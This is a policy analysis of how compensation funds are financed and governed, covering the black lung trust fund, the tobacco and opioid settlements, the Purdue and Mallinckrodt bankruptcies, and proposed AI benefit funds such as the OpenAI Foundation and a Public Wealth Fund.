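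The decline of coal did more damage to the fund. US production fell from about 1 billion tons in 2014 to 728 million in 2016, the lowest level since 1978, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020). Exports, which made up 14 percent of production in the first nine months of 2022, are exempt because the Constitution bars taxes on them. The tax also cannot exceed 4.4 percent of the sale price, so surface coal that sells for less than $12.50 a ton is taxed at less than 55 cents a ton. This limit applied to about half of surface coal in fiscal 2021.

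### Borrowing to repay loans

Whenever the tax falls short, the Treasury lends the fund the difference and charges interest. Congress suspended the interest for five years in the late 1980s, but the debt started growing again when the suspension ended.

In 2008 Congress forgave $6.4 billion of the fund's debt and refinanced another $6.5 billion with bonds that pay nothing until they mature. These sums total more than the $10.4 billion the fund owed, probably because the law used the market value of the fund's old high-interest loans. The debt fell to $6.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2009, and the government expected the fund to repay it by 2040.

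Coal tax receipts then fell below the forecast. The fund has had to take short-term loans to pay off the bonds as they mature, and then larger ones to repay the earlier loans.

| Fiscal year | Borrowed from the Treasury |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.9 billion |
| 2021 | $2.2 billion |
| 2023 | $2.7 billion |
| 2027 (projected) | $4.2 billion |

The fund's total debt was $4.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2021, including that year's loan. In its 2027 budget, the Department of Labor expects the fund to repay $3.8 billion of short-term loans and borrow $4.2 billion. It also still owes money on the 2008 bonds.

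The same budget includes $291 million for interest (59 percent of the total), $115 million for benefits and $90 million for administration. Administration is high relative to benefits partly because it includes the cost of deciding and litigating claims that companies end up paying.

In fiscal 2025 the fund's receipts covered all benefits and administration and a tenth of its debt costs. For 2027 the department expects the tax to cover administration and only 44 percent of benefits, which implies receipts of about $140 million. That is less than half of the interest alone.

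This projection may be too gloomy. Revenue was $281 million in 2025, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report March 2026* (2026), and the budget gives no reason for such a steep fall except the long decline in coal production. But Labor Department officials estimated that the debt would exceed $13 billion by 2050 even at the higher tax rates, according to *Black Lung Benefits Program* (Barnes, 2024), GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

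### The fight over the tax rate

Until 2022, the higher rates were temporary. The 1986 law that raised them included an eventual drop back to 50 and 25 cents, and later laws only postponed the date. Opponents could therefore lower the tax just by preventing a vote on an extension.

The tax rates fell by more than half in January 2019 and recovered a year later. They fell again in January 2022 and stayed low until October, when the Inflation Reduction Act made the higher rates permanent. The fund took in $180 million in fiscal 2022, when the lower rates applied for nine months, and $295 million the following year. The second lapse therefore cost the fund roughly $110 million.

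Miners' groups campaigned for an extension before both lapses. Gary Hairston, a West Virginia miner with black lung whose last employer had gone bankrupt, complained that politicians talked about supporting miners until they had to pay for it. Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell and others had promised to act, according to Public News Service's *With Congressional Inaction, Black-Lung Funding Gutted* (2018). Before the second lapse ended, Arvin Hanshaw, leader of a local miners' association, warned that miners could not afford oxygen and inhalers without their benefits (Public News Service (2022)).

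Coal companies lobbied to let the rates fall, and they had a reasonable case. Congress had described the higher rates as temporary. Much of the debt came from interest and from benefits for sick miners whose employers no longer existed, so the tax made surviving companies, which were also losing customers, pay for the failures of others.

However, the lower rate saved underground mines at most 60 cents a ton, or 1.2 percent of the price of coal selling at $50. It also would not have covered current costs. For fiscal 2021 to 2025, official projections put benefits and administration at $1.1 billion. The tax would have raised about $0.8 billion without the 2022 law and nearly $1.2 billion with it. The lower rate would therefore have added to the old debt, although the companies were right that a higher tax could not clear it.

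### Companies that insured themselves

Coal companies must either buy insurance for black lung benefits or get the Labor Department's permission to insure themselves. A company that insures itself posts collateral, which the government can use if the company fails. GAO looked at eight coal companies that filed for bankruptcy from 2014 through 2016 and found that three of them, all self-insured, had passed their liabilities to the fund.

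| Company | People affected | Liability passed to the fund ($ million) | Collateral ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | 1,839 | 494 | 12 |
| Patriot Coal | 993 | 230 | 15 |
| James River Coal | 490 | 141 | 0.4 |
| All three | 3,322 | 865 | 27.4 |

The collateral equaled about 3 percent of the liability. In June 2019 the department had estimated the liability at no more than $325 million. It raised the estimate within seven months because miners were winning more claims, treatment cost more and the department had underestimated Patriot's future claims.

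GAO blamed weak oversight by the Department of Labor, which had not counted future claims when it set collateral, had not reviewed companies regularly, and had not always withdrawn their permission to self-insure when it should have. The later bankruptcies of Westmoreland Coal and Murray Energy were expected to add $61.1 million to the fund's liabilities.

These bankruptcies show a weakness in the fund's design, though most of its debt is older. When coal sales fall, the tax raises less money, while more companies fail and leave the fund to pay their sick miners' benefits.

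The fund's obligations may also grow because the remaining coal is more dangerous to mine. Miners in Central Appalachia increasingly cut through rock to reach thin seams, which releases silica dust. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by advocates for miners, cites government research reported in August 2026 that found 32.5 percent of the region's long-serving miners had black lung, the highest rate since 1978.

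### A collateral rule and the proposal to replace it

In February 2020 the Labor Department asked 14 self-insured companies for about $251 million in collateral. Seven complied, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the money. The other seven appealed, and by November 2021 the department had still not obtained $186 million of the total. One company had posted $2.5 million against an estimated liability of $93.8 million.

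The Department of Labor issued new procedures in December 2020 and withdrew them two months later, after a change of administration. In 2023 it proposed that self-insurers post security equal to 120 percent of their estimated liabilities. The final rule, *Black Lung Benefits Act*, required 100 percent and took effect in January 2025.

The department may never have enforced the rule. Two House Democrats said their staff had heard from several parties that the department was not enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden’s Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025). The department's reply did not address the reports and said only that it was considering alternatives, according to Safety+Health's *Lawmakers push DOL for ‘fully responsive’ answers to questions*.

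In July 2026 the Department of Labor proposed a replacement rule, *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026), and public comments closed on September 28. The proposal would base each company's collateral on a score of its financial strength, and the strongest companies would post as little as 10 percent. Companies would have up to three years to post it, instead of one, according to *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026), a statement from the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which opposes the change.

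Scoring companies would let healthy ones use money that full collateral ties up, and most of them will not fail soon. But black lung benefits last for decades, and the department would have to demand more collateral when a company's finances were deteriorating. By then, as Carter points out, the company may have little cash or credit left. If a company with $100 million in liabilities failed after posting only 10 percent, the fund would be left with $90 million. The appeals after 2020 suggest that the department would struggle to collect more in time.

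### What state backing did for miners and for the industry

The fund served qualifying miners well. A miner whose employer went bankrupt could receive the same monthly benefit as one whose employer survived. In 2002, by contrast, the Manville trust paid people with mesothelioma 5 percent of the scheduled value of their claims. Black lung benefits avoided such cuts because the law appropriates "such sums as may be necessary" to pay them, however much the tax raises.

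When the fund ran short in 1981, Congress raised the tax and tightened the tests for new claims. Some later miners therefore got nothing for claims that would have been paid earlier, despite the fund's state backing. The effect on them resembled that of a depleted trust, although the fund never had to cut a payment percentage.

The guarantee worked much less well for taxpayers. Congress created the fund to move the cost of black lung from the public to the coal industry, but taxpayers absorbed $6.4 billion of that cost in 2008 and will probably have to absorb more. State backing also made it easier to neglect the fund's finances. Congress could let the tax lapse, and the Labor Department could accept too little collateral, without any miner missing a check. James Hardie came under much more pressure to pay because its victims' fund was about to run out.

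### What a tax on output can support

Revenue from a tax on output equals the rate times the output taxed, but the fund's costs depend on how many people the industry has already harmed. Suppose a fund needs $200 million a year. A tax of 40 cents a ton is enough if companies sell 500 million tons, but at 100 million tons the rate would have to be $2. That increase might reduce sales further, and legislators would have to approve it while the industry was asking for relief. Tobacco companies' settlement payments to US states also fall as cigarette sales decline.

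Letting the tax rate rise automatically with costs, as Congress considered in 1977, would remove the need for repeated votes, but the tax would still fail if the industry became too small to pay it. A fund that promises fixed benefits therefore needs either a government guarantee or reserves built up while the industry is prosperous.

AI is growing quickly, so a tax on it would not face a shrinking base at first. But revenue from Weinberg's proposed 10 percent surcharge on tokens would depend on what customers spend. If the price of tokens halved while use rose by 50 percent, the surcharge would raise a quarter less, even if more workers were losing their jobs. It could also miss AI companies' use of their own models and anyone who runs a free model on a private computer. The coal tax does cover coal that producers use themselves, as when a steel company burns coal from its own mines.

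## Tobacco and opioid settlements: money paid to governments on people's behalf

The federal government backs the miners' fund, but each miner still receives his own check. In the settlements over cigarettes and opioid painkillers, companies pay most of the money to states, counties and cities, which spend it on behalf of the people harmed.

### A tobacco settlement with no spending rules

In the 1990s, states sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four of the largest companies settled with 46 states in the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately. The companies promised the 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, according to GAO, and yearly payments without end after that, but individual smokers received nothing.

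Each payment starts from a fixed sum, which rises annually by 3 percent or the inflation rate, whichever is higher, and falls almost in proportion to the drop in cigarette shipments since 1997. After 25 years of 3 percent increases, a state's fixed sum of $100 million would grow to $209 million, but if shipments had fallen by 60 percent, the state would receive about $86 million. If prices had also risen by 3 percent a year, that would buy what $41 million bought at the start.

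States could spend the money on anything, as GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2001) noted, because it legally reimbursed them for health costs they had already paid. From fiscal 2000 through 2005 the 46 states received $52.6 billion, according to American Medical News (2007), citing GAO. In fiscal 2004 they put the largest share toward budget shortfalls, GAO found. The next year, health programs received the largest share, 32 percent of $5.8 billion, according to *Tobacco Settlement*, a summary of GAO's report by the nonprofit SSTI. State budget offices classified their own spending, so "health" may include costs that a state would have paid anyway.

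Much less went to stopping people from smoking. In fiscal 2026 the states budgeted $728.6 million for programs that prevent smoking or help people quit, against $3.3 billion recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. That is 22 percent of the recommended level and, according to the same group's *Broken Promises to Our Children*, 3.4 percent of the $21.7 billion that states will collect from tobacco that year. That revenue includes $14.7 billion in taxes, but prevention spending still equals only about a tenth of the $7 billion in settlement payments.

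The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids lobbies for more prevention spending, but its yearly totals also show that the settlement did some good. Only three states had spent anything on prevention before 1999. By fiscal 2002 the total had reached $749.7 million, according to the campaign's *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. It then fell by 39 percent over ten years and did not pass its 2002 level until 2025, even before adjusting for inflation. States kept the programs going, but nothing stopped them from cutting the funding when budgets were tight.

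### Selling the future payments

Many states raised cash immediately by selling bonds that they promised to repay from their future yearly tobacco payments.

Suppose a state expects $100 million a year for 25 years, or $2.5 billion in total. Investors who want a return of 6 percent a year will pay about $1.28 billion for the right to those payments. If the state uses the cash to close one year's deficit, it has no tobacco money for the next 25 years, and later governors must find other money for the people who fall ill in that time.

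The sale can also protect the state if people smoke less than expected, because most such bonds are backed only by the tobacco payments and investors bear the loss. If the payments in this example shrank by 3 percent a year, they would be worth about $990 million, and investors who had paid $1.28 billion would lose $290 million. Investors usually allow for some decline and pay less at the start. But a state that sold early and put the cash into a reserve could have protected its future beneficiaries better than one that kept the payments.

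GAO's figures suggest that many states used the cash quickly. According to SSTI, the states received an average of $9.3 billion a year in the first five years, including bond proceeds. In fiscal 2005 they received only $5.8 billion, mainly because they sold far fewer bonds. They used 24 percent of that, about $1.4 billion, to repay investors.

States that kept their payments had a financial interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict won by smokers. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment, and attorneys general from other states asked the court to accept a smaller bond. The agreement also reduces a state's payments if the companies that signed it lose customers to rivals outside it, unless the state enforces a law requiring those rivals to set money aside for future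 claims.

A 10 percent fall in tobacco sales would now cost the states roughly $2 billion a year in settlement payments and taxes. States can still gain revenue while discouraging smoking, since raising a cigarette tax usually does both and they collect twice as much from tobacco taxes as from the settlement. The conflict of interest is sharper when a state has to choose between keeping a company solvent and protecting the people suing it, as in Illinois.

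### What the opioid settlements changed

Companies that made, distributed or sold opioid painkillers are expected to pay state and local governments about $60 billion over nearly two decades, according to *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026). To try to avoid a repeat of the tobacco settlement, negotiators of the largest agreements, with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, required governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on opioid remediation, which means treating and preventing addiction and dealing with its effects. If that requirement applied to the whole $60 billion, governments could spend up to $9 billion on anything they chose.

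The agreements list a broad range of approved uses. The categories that KFF Health News (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, uses to track the money include housing, legal aid and job training for people in recovery; counseling in jails; syringe programs; research; and addiction prevention. A town can describe many purchases as prevention. Pattani (2026), in *Leadership Vacuum*, described the list as loose suggestions with no strict requirements.

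Each state decides who controls the money, usually dividing it among the state government, counties and cities. Some states have also created councils to award money or give advice. In Georgia, a trust distributes the state and regional shares and publishes each grant on a public dashboard, according to NASHP, an organization of state health officials. Nationwide, local officials control nearly half the money. Louisiana gave 20 percent to its sheriffs, who spent millions on police equipment and technology (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026, *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash*).

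Reporting has been the weakest part. About a fifth of the money in 2024 could not be traced through public records, according to KFF Health News' *From Narcan to Gun Silencers, Opioid Settlement Cash Pays Law Enforcement Tabs*. Mississippi published no substantive reports that year. Maine, Maryland and Kentucky have since started requiring local governments to report their spending. But in 2025 only three states had a specific process for reporting misuse, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid settlement funds misused nationwide*.

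In New York, nobody took responsibility for supervising how counties spent opioid settlement money. The commissioner of the state's addiction agency told its advisory board in February 2025 that the agency "has no oversight" over the 46 percent that goes directly to counties. The attorney general's office, which had led the litigation, said that supervision belonged to other state and local bodies. The state comptroller began an audit in February 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *How is $58B in opioid settlement money being spent?*. Counties had bought surveillance cameras, tools for opening locked phones and goggles that simulate drunkenness, according to HealthDay.

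### How much of the money governments misused

KFF Health News, the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and the nonprofit Shatterproof have built the most complete record of the spending. For 2024, they recorded $2.7 billion that governments had spent or committed. At least $1.1 billion of it went to treatment ($615 million), overdose-reversal drugs and training ($279 million), and housing for people with addictions ($227 million). For 2025, they recorded $3.7 billion across about 17,500 entries. The two years are hard to compare because each year's database depends on which governments published reports.

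The 2025 entries include $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana, $84,000 for ordinary city expenses in Mullens, West Virginia, and $36,200 for a pickleball court in the same state. *Opioid settlement spending shows need for more oversight, NJ advocates warn* (DiFilippo, 2026) reported that governments in New Jersey received more than $60 million over the past year and that some of the money went to bounce houses, DJs, police dogs and pet sitting.

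The four examples above attract attention because they are absurd, but they total only about $400,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the money reported for 2025. Law enforcement received $61 million in 2024, about 2 percent, and $18 million of that was for a Texas program that includes supplying officers with overdose-reversal drugs. The opioid rules appear to have directed far more money to the intended purpose than the tobacco settlement did. It is too early to be sure, because tobacco prevention spending was also high in the first few years and fell later.

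Some governments have spent almost none of their settlement money. New Mexico's state auditor found that about half of the state's counties and most of its municipalities had spent none of the $110 million paid by mid-2026, while the state had the country's largest rise in overdose deaths (Boyd, 2026, *NM cities slow to spend $110M in opioid settlement funds*). The reasons included a shortage of treatment providers and poor coordination. These local governments were not saving the money under any plan, though holding money back can be prudent when a fund must last for decades.

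### Replacing money that governments already spent

A larger problem is that a government can obey the spending rules and still leave addiction services no better off. Suppose a state spends $100 million a year of its own tax revenue on treatment and receives $40 million in opioid settlement money. It puts all $40 million into treatment and cuts its own contribution to $60 million. Every settlement dollar has gone to an approved use, but treatment still receives $100 million, and the state has $40 million more for other things.

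This is legal in most places. New Jersey lawmakers gave health systems $45 million of opioid money, more than a hundred times the cost of the four odd purchases combined, to help offset expected losses in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Los Angeles County used $1 million for firefighters' pay and benefits and planned to do so again. New Brunswick, New Jersey, spent $520,000 on "homeless services", which it reported to the state as "budgetary offsets and allocations" (Pattani, 2026, *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness*). Spears and Pattani (2026), in *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*, reported a similar dispute over the District of Columbia's 2027 budget.

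Officials can reasonably defend replacing state money with settlement money when the alternative is a cut. If New Jersey's hospitals would otherwise have closed addiction clinics, the $45 million may have saved services that already worked. But nobody can observe what the state would have done without the money. A rule could require a government to keep its own addiction spending at or above its earlier level before it uses settlement money, but the rule would need exceptions for recessions. Colorado has issued guidance against such replacement, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the money "can't be part of budget games".

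Connecticut's housing program avoids the problem. The state put $58.6 million into rental vouchers, case managers and moving costs for people with a verified addiction. One participant, who had lived on the street or in prison for most of his adult life, moved into his own apartment in September 2026. The program has its own budget and eligibility test, so it is easy to see what the settlement paid for.

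### What Purdue's victims receive

The bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, is one of the few opioid cases with a substantial fund for individuals. The company filed in 2019, and a court approved a plan in 2021. Under that plan, the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, would have contributed billions of dollars in exchange for protection from all future opioid lawsuits, although the family was not bankrupt.

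In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the bankruptcy code does not let a court protect people who are not bankrupt themselves from lawsuits by claimants who have not agreed to it. Section 524(g) allows injunctions that protect others besides the bankrupt company, but only in asbestos cases. After a year of mediation, the parties agreed on a new plan, which the bankruptcy court approved in November 2025 and which took effect on May 1, 2026. It provides about $7.4 billion, of which the Sacklers will pay up to $6.5 billion to $7 billion, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, a statement by Purdue's lawyers, Davis Polk. Anyone who refuses a payment can still sue the family, according to ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*.

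Governments will receive most of the money. Individuals will receive up to $865 million, or about 12 percent. The table compares the terms for individuals under the two plans, using Purdue Pharma's 2021 statement, Davis Polk's figures and an investigation by ProPublica and The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| | 2021 plan | Plan in force since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for individuals | $700–750 million | up to $865 million |
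| Minimum payment | $3,500 | $8,000 |
| Estimated payment for an overdose death | $48,000 | as little as $8,000 |
| Proof that the person used Purdue's opioids | a sworn statement could be enough | records of a prescription |
| Suits against the Sacklers | barred for everyone | barred only for those who accept payment |

The ruling therefore gave victims a right to refuse, and the family added $100 million to the victims' fund. The reasons for the other changes are less clear. Court records give no reason why the negotiators dropped sworn statements, and the Supreme Court's decision did not require them to. The change matters because many victims took the drug decades ago, and pharmacies generally have to keep prescription records for only a few years.

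Nearly 140,000 people had filed claims, but only about 63,000 sent in evidence by the July 2025 deadline. In 2026 the judge approved a request to remove most of the other 80,000 or so. If law firms' and trust costs take $100 million and all 63,000 people qualify, they would receive about $12,100 each on average. That fits the expected payments of about $8,000 or $16,000, depending on how long someone took the drug. If all 140,000 qualified, the average would be about $5,500. Strict proof requirements raise payments for people who kept their records at the expense of those who did not.

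Two firms that signed up 30,000 claimants charge up to 40 percent, which could leave a family with $4,800 of an $8,000 payment. In similar opioid trusts with the same administrator, running costs have used up between about 15 percent and more than a quarter of the awards.

Supporters of the plan have a serious argument. According to The Daily Record (2026), Edward Neiger, whose firm is one of those two, said other lawyers in the negotiations insisted on proof close to what a lawsuit would require, and that the choice was to accept this or "blow up the settlement". No individual has ever won a personal lawsuit against Purdue or the Sacklers. Judge Sean Lane called the burden of proof "very modest". False claims were also a risk, since anyone can sign a statement about pills taken in 2001. But the Dalkon Shield trust had limited the same risk by paying only a small sum to claimants whose only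 evidence was a signed statement, and Purdue's negotiators could have done something similar.

The victims' consent is harder to defend. About 58,000 of them voted, almost all in favor. Nearly two dozen victims, including some who had voted yes, told ProPublica they had not known about the stricter rules. Cheryl Juaire, who lost two sons to overdoses and represented victims on the official committee, did not recall its lawyers telling her about the change. She still supports the plan because the case had dragged on too long.

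### Mallinckrodt's broken promise

Mallinckrodt, a maker of generic opioids, left its first bankruptcy in June 2022 after promising $1.7 billion to settle about 3,000 opioid lawsuits. It paid $450 million upfront and owed the rest in installments to a trust for governments and individual victims. Those payments depended largely on sales of other drugs, especially Acthar Gel, a treatment for multiple sclerosis and infantile spasms. Acthar's sales fell 20 percent in the first half of 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Court OKs Mallinckrodt Restructuring, $1 Billion Cut to Opioid Settlement* (2023).

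Mallinckrodt's next installment, $200 million, was due in June 2023. Some of its lenders urged it to skip or delay the payment, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), and it did not pay. In August it filed for bankruptcy again. The trust accepted a final $250 million and gave up the remaining $1 billion or so, as Claims Journal's *Mallinckrodt Second Bankruptcy Would Cut $1 Billion From Opioid Settlement* (2023) reported. The trust recovered about 20% of the $1.275 billion it was owed, though that figure slightly exaggerates the loss because payments due years later are worth less than cash today.

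As an unsecured creditor, the trust had no claim on any particular asset and ranked behind lenders who did. The lenders with the first claim on Mallinckrodt's assets had their debt cut from $2.86 billion to $1.65 billion but received 92.3 percent of the reorganized company's shares, according to Davis Polk's *Mallinckrodt prepackaged chapter 11 filing and restructuring support agreement*. Lenders with the second claim received the other 7.7 percent. The opioid trust received no shares, so it would gain nothing if the company recovered.

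According to Bloomberg Law's *Mallinckrodt Trust Says ‘Gruesome’ Deal Was Best It Could Do* (2023), David Molton, a lawyer for the trust, called the decision "particularly gruesome" but said it at least secured some of the money. The trustees were in a weak position and were probably right that holding out would have been worse. The mistake came in 2022, when the first plan left $1.275 billion of promised payments without collateral.

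Other creditors had better terms. The US government's separate settlement over Acthar had a "snapback" clause that took effect if the company went bankrupt again before paying in full, according to Reorg, a financial news service. Such clauses usually restore the creditor's original, larger claim. The Sacklers' contract, also called a *Master Settlement Agreement* (2026), has credit support annexes, which set out the security behind later payments. Those payments include $500 million in each of 2027 and 2028 and $400 million in 2029, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*.

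### Whether to pay governments or people

Opioid addiction harmed people who could never file a claim. Ambulance services, foster homes and hospitals bore some of the cost, and many people now addicted to street drugs never took a pill from the companies that settled. A county can give these people overdose-reversal drugs or a place in treatment without requiring proof of a decades-old prescription. Some of the 80,000 people who missed Purdue's deadline may benefit from such programs, but the programs will not compensate those whose children died.

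Governments can also reach people cheaply. If the $60 billion were split equally among about 340 million Americans, each would get about $176 over nearly two decades, or less than $10 a year. That is too little to change anyone's life, and even small processing costs would take much of it. The same money can pay for thousands of clinics. This argument is much weaker where the harm is large and individual, as it was for Purdue's claimants, some of whom told the court that only the victims should be paid.

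The main objection to giving governments the money is that their officials answer to voters. Steven Schetrom, a commissioner in Hardy County, West Virginia, explained his commission's aim of spending a quarter of its money on law enforcement as "how my population would like me to vote". Commissioners are supposed to follow their voters' wishes, but most voters are not addicted to opioids, and many people who are addicted do not vote. Cris Meadows, the city manager of Oak Hill in the same state, raised a more practical objection after his city spent more than $67,000 on a drone and cameras. He said that small governments are not set up to run treatment programs and that a large grant system would have done it better.

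Elizabeth Burke Beaty, who is in recovery and runs a support center in New Jersey, wants the people who lost the most to decide how to spend the settlement money. They know which services are missing, though they might also favor the organizations they run. New Jersey's settlement advisory council and attorney general opposed the $45 million transfer to health systems, but lawmakers approved it.

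## The AI benefit funds now proposed or in being

Like the opioid settlements, AI benefit funds must choose between paying people directly and paying others to help them. Most are still proposals. The exception is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights, more than twelve times what PG&E promised the Fire Victim Trust.

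### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26 percent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

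The Foundation's first tax filing since the change valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report by the New York Times, which obtained the filing. If the rights to further shares are the warrant, about a sixth of the Foundation's reported wealth depends on a tenfold rise in the share price. The shares it already holds are also hard to sell, because OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but had not settled the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

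The Foundation's board chooses its own members and appoints all the company's directors. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. One of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year. The eighth director, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee, which can stop the release of a model. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". But if the Foundation wanted to sell a tenth of its shares to pay for grants when the company needed to raise money, the sale could lower the price new investors would pay, and almost everyone deciding on it would also owe a duty to the company.

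California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments, according to Delaware News (2025). In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that the mission takes priority over profit only in those decisions. It says the Foundation's control over everything else amounts to hiring and firing directors, whereas the nonprofit used to control the company's management.

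The Foundation gives its money to organizations, including about $41 million to more than 200 of them in 2025. In October 2026 it announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., that provide community services, arts or journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Giving to organizations is a reasonable way to spend money meant for all of humanity, since $167 billion shared among eight billion people would be a single payment of about $20 each.

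The 2025 total is a poor guide to the Foundation's generosity, because the Foundation started that year with only $14 million and received its shares in October. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*), or 0.6 percent of its assets at the end of 2025. By early December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (2026).

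US law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their investments each year, which would be $7 billion on the Foundation's $140.2 billion of shares. Such foundations also usually cannot keep more than 20 percent of a company. Neither rule applies here because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. The agreement with California neither sets a minimum for grants nor requires the Foundation to diversify its investments. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had almost all its assets in one company, compared with 57 percent for the Fire Victim Trust four years earlier.

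Members of the public cannot take the Foundation to arbitration or court, as claimants rejected by an asbestos trust can. Its directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries", but only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so enforcement is up to the attorney general. The Foundation is still better supervised than the asbestos trusts were. The attorney general's office can meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. It must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control, to weaker rights for the Foundation's special shares, or to a headquarters outside California. Grants and ordinary share sales require no notice.

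Other nonprofits have doubts about the Foundation's independence. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". So far there is no evidence that the company has directed grants for its own benefit, and the October grants let recipients use any AI product or none. There will be better evidence of the Foundation's independence when it spends billions, or when its safety committee has to decide whether to stop a profitable model. A 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $14 billion, fourteen times the grants it approved in 2026.

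### Alaska's dividend and its abandoned formula

Proposals to pay citizens directly usually cite the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska's voters created it in 1976 by amending the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties. The constitution lets the state spend only the fund's earnings. The governor appoints the trustees. Since 1982, nearly every resident has received an equal payment each year.

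Alaska law set the payment by a formula that gave residents equal shares of roughly half the fund's average yearly earnings over five years. Officials followed the formula until 2016, when oil prices had fallen and the state had a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payments, cutting each from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor because the constitution requires the legislature to approve spending every year, and an ordinary law could not override that.

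Since then, legislators have set the payment in each year's budget, where it competes with schools and other services. It was $3,284 in 2022 (including one-time help with energy costs), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund is intact and holds more than $80 billion. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital, but only an ordinary law covers the payments, so politicians who needed money were able to cut the payments but not spend the capital.

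### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and Anthropic's ideas

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would resemble Alaska's Permanent Fund but have no oil royalties to finance it. The fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider range of firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from. The passage on the fund that Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* does not specify managers, a payout formula or a way for citizens to challenge a decision.

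OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI received more than 400 responses and in August awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop the ideas. As of December 2026 the fund is still a proposal.

Altman has separately suggested filling such a fund through a yearly tax on companies above a certain size, paid in shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax, the fund would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years and about half after 27. Investors would have time to adjust, but the fund would have little to pay out at first, when workers might already be losing their jobs.

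Spreading the fund's investments would limit its losses if AI shares fell. If AI companies made up a fifth of the fund and their shares lost half their value, the fund would lose a tenth of its value. But the fund would also gain less if AI companies came to earn a large share of the world's profits, the possibility that motivates the proposal.

OpenAI has also reportedly offered the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, that stake would be worth $25 billion, or about $74 per American.

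In October 2025, Anthropic published policy ideas for different levels of AI disruption to work. It suggested taxes on computing or tokens for moderate disruption, and national funds with stakes in AI companies for faster and more severe change. It wrote that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" and share the wealth more equitably, a line that Sanders quotes in his bill as evidence of industry support. But Anthropic's support for the general idea does not amount to support for a 50 percent tax.

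### What the Sanders bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, is much more specific. It covers any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centers, the chips and computers that run AI, large AI models or advanced robots. It would therefore include many companies that sell equipment to AI developers. A covered company would have to separate any other businesses it has within 90 days.

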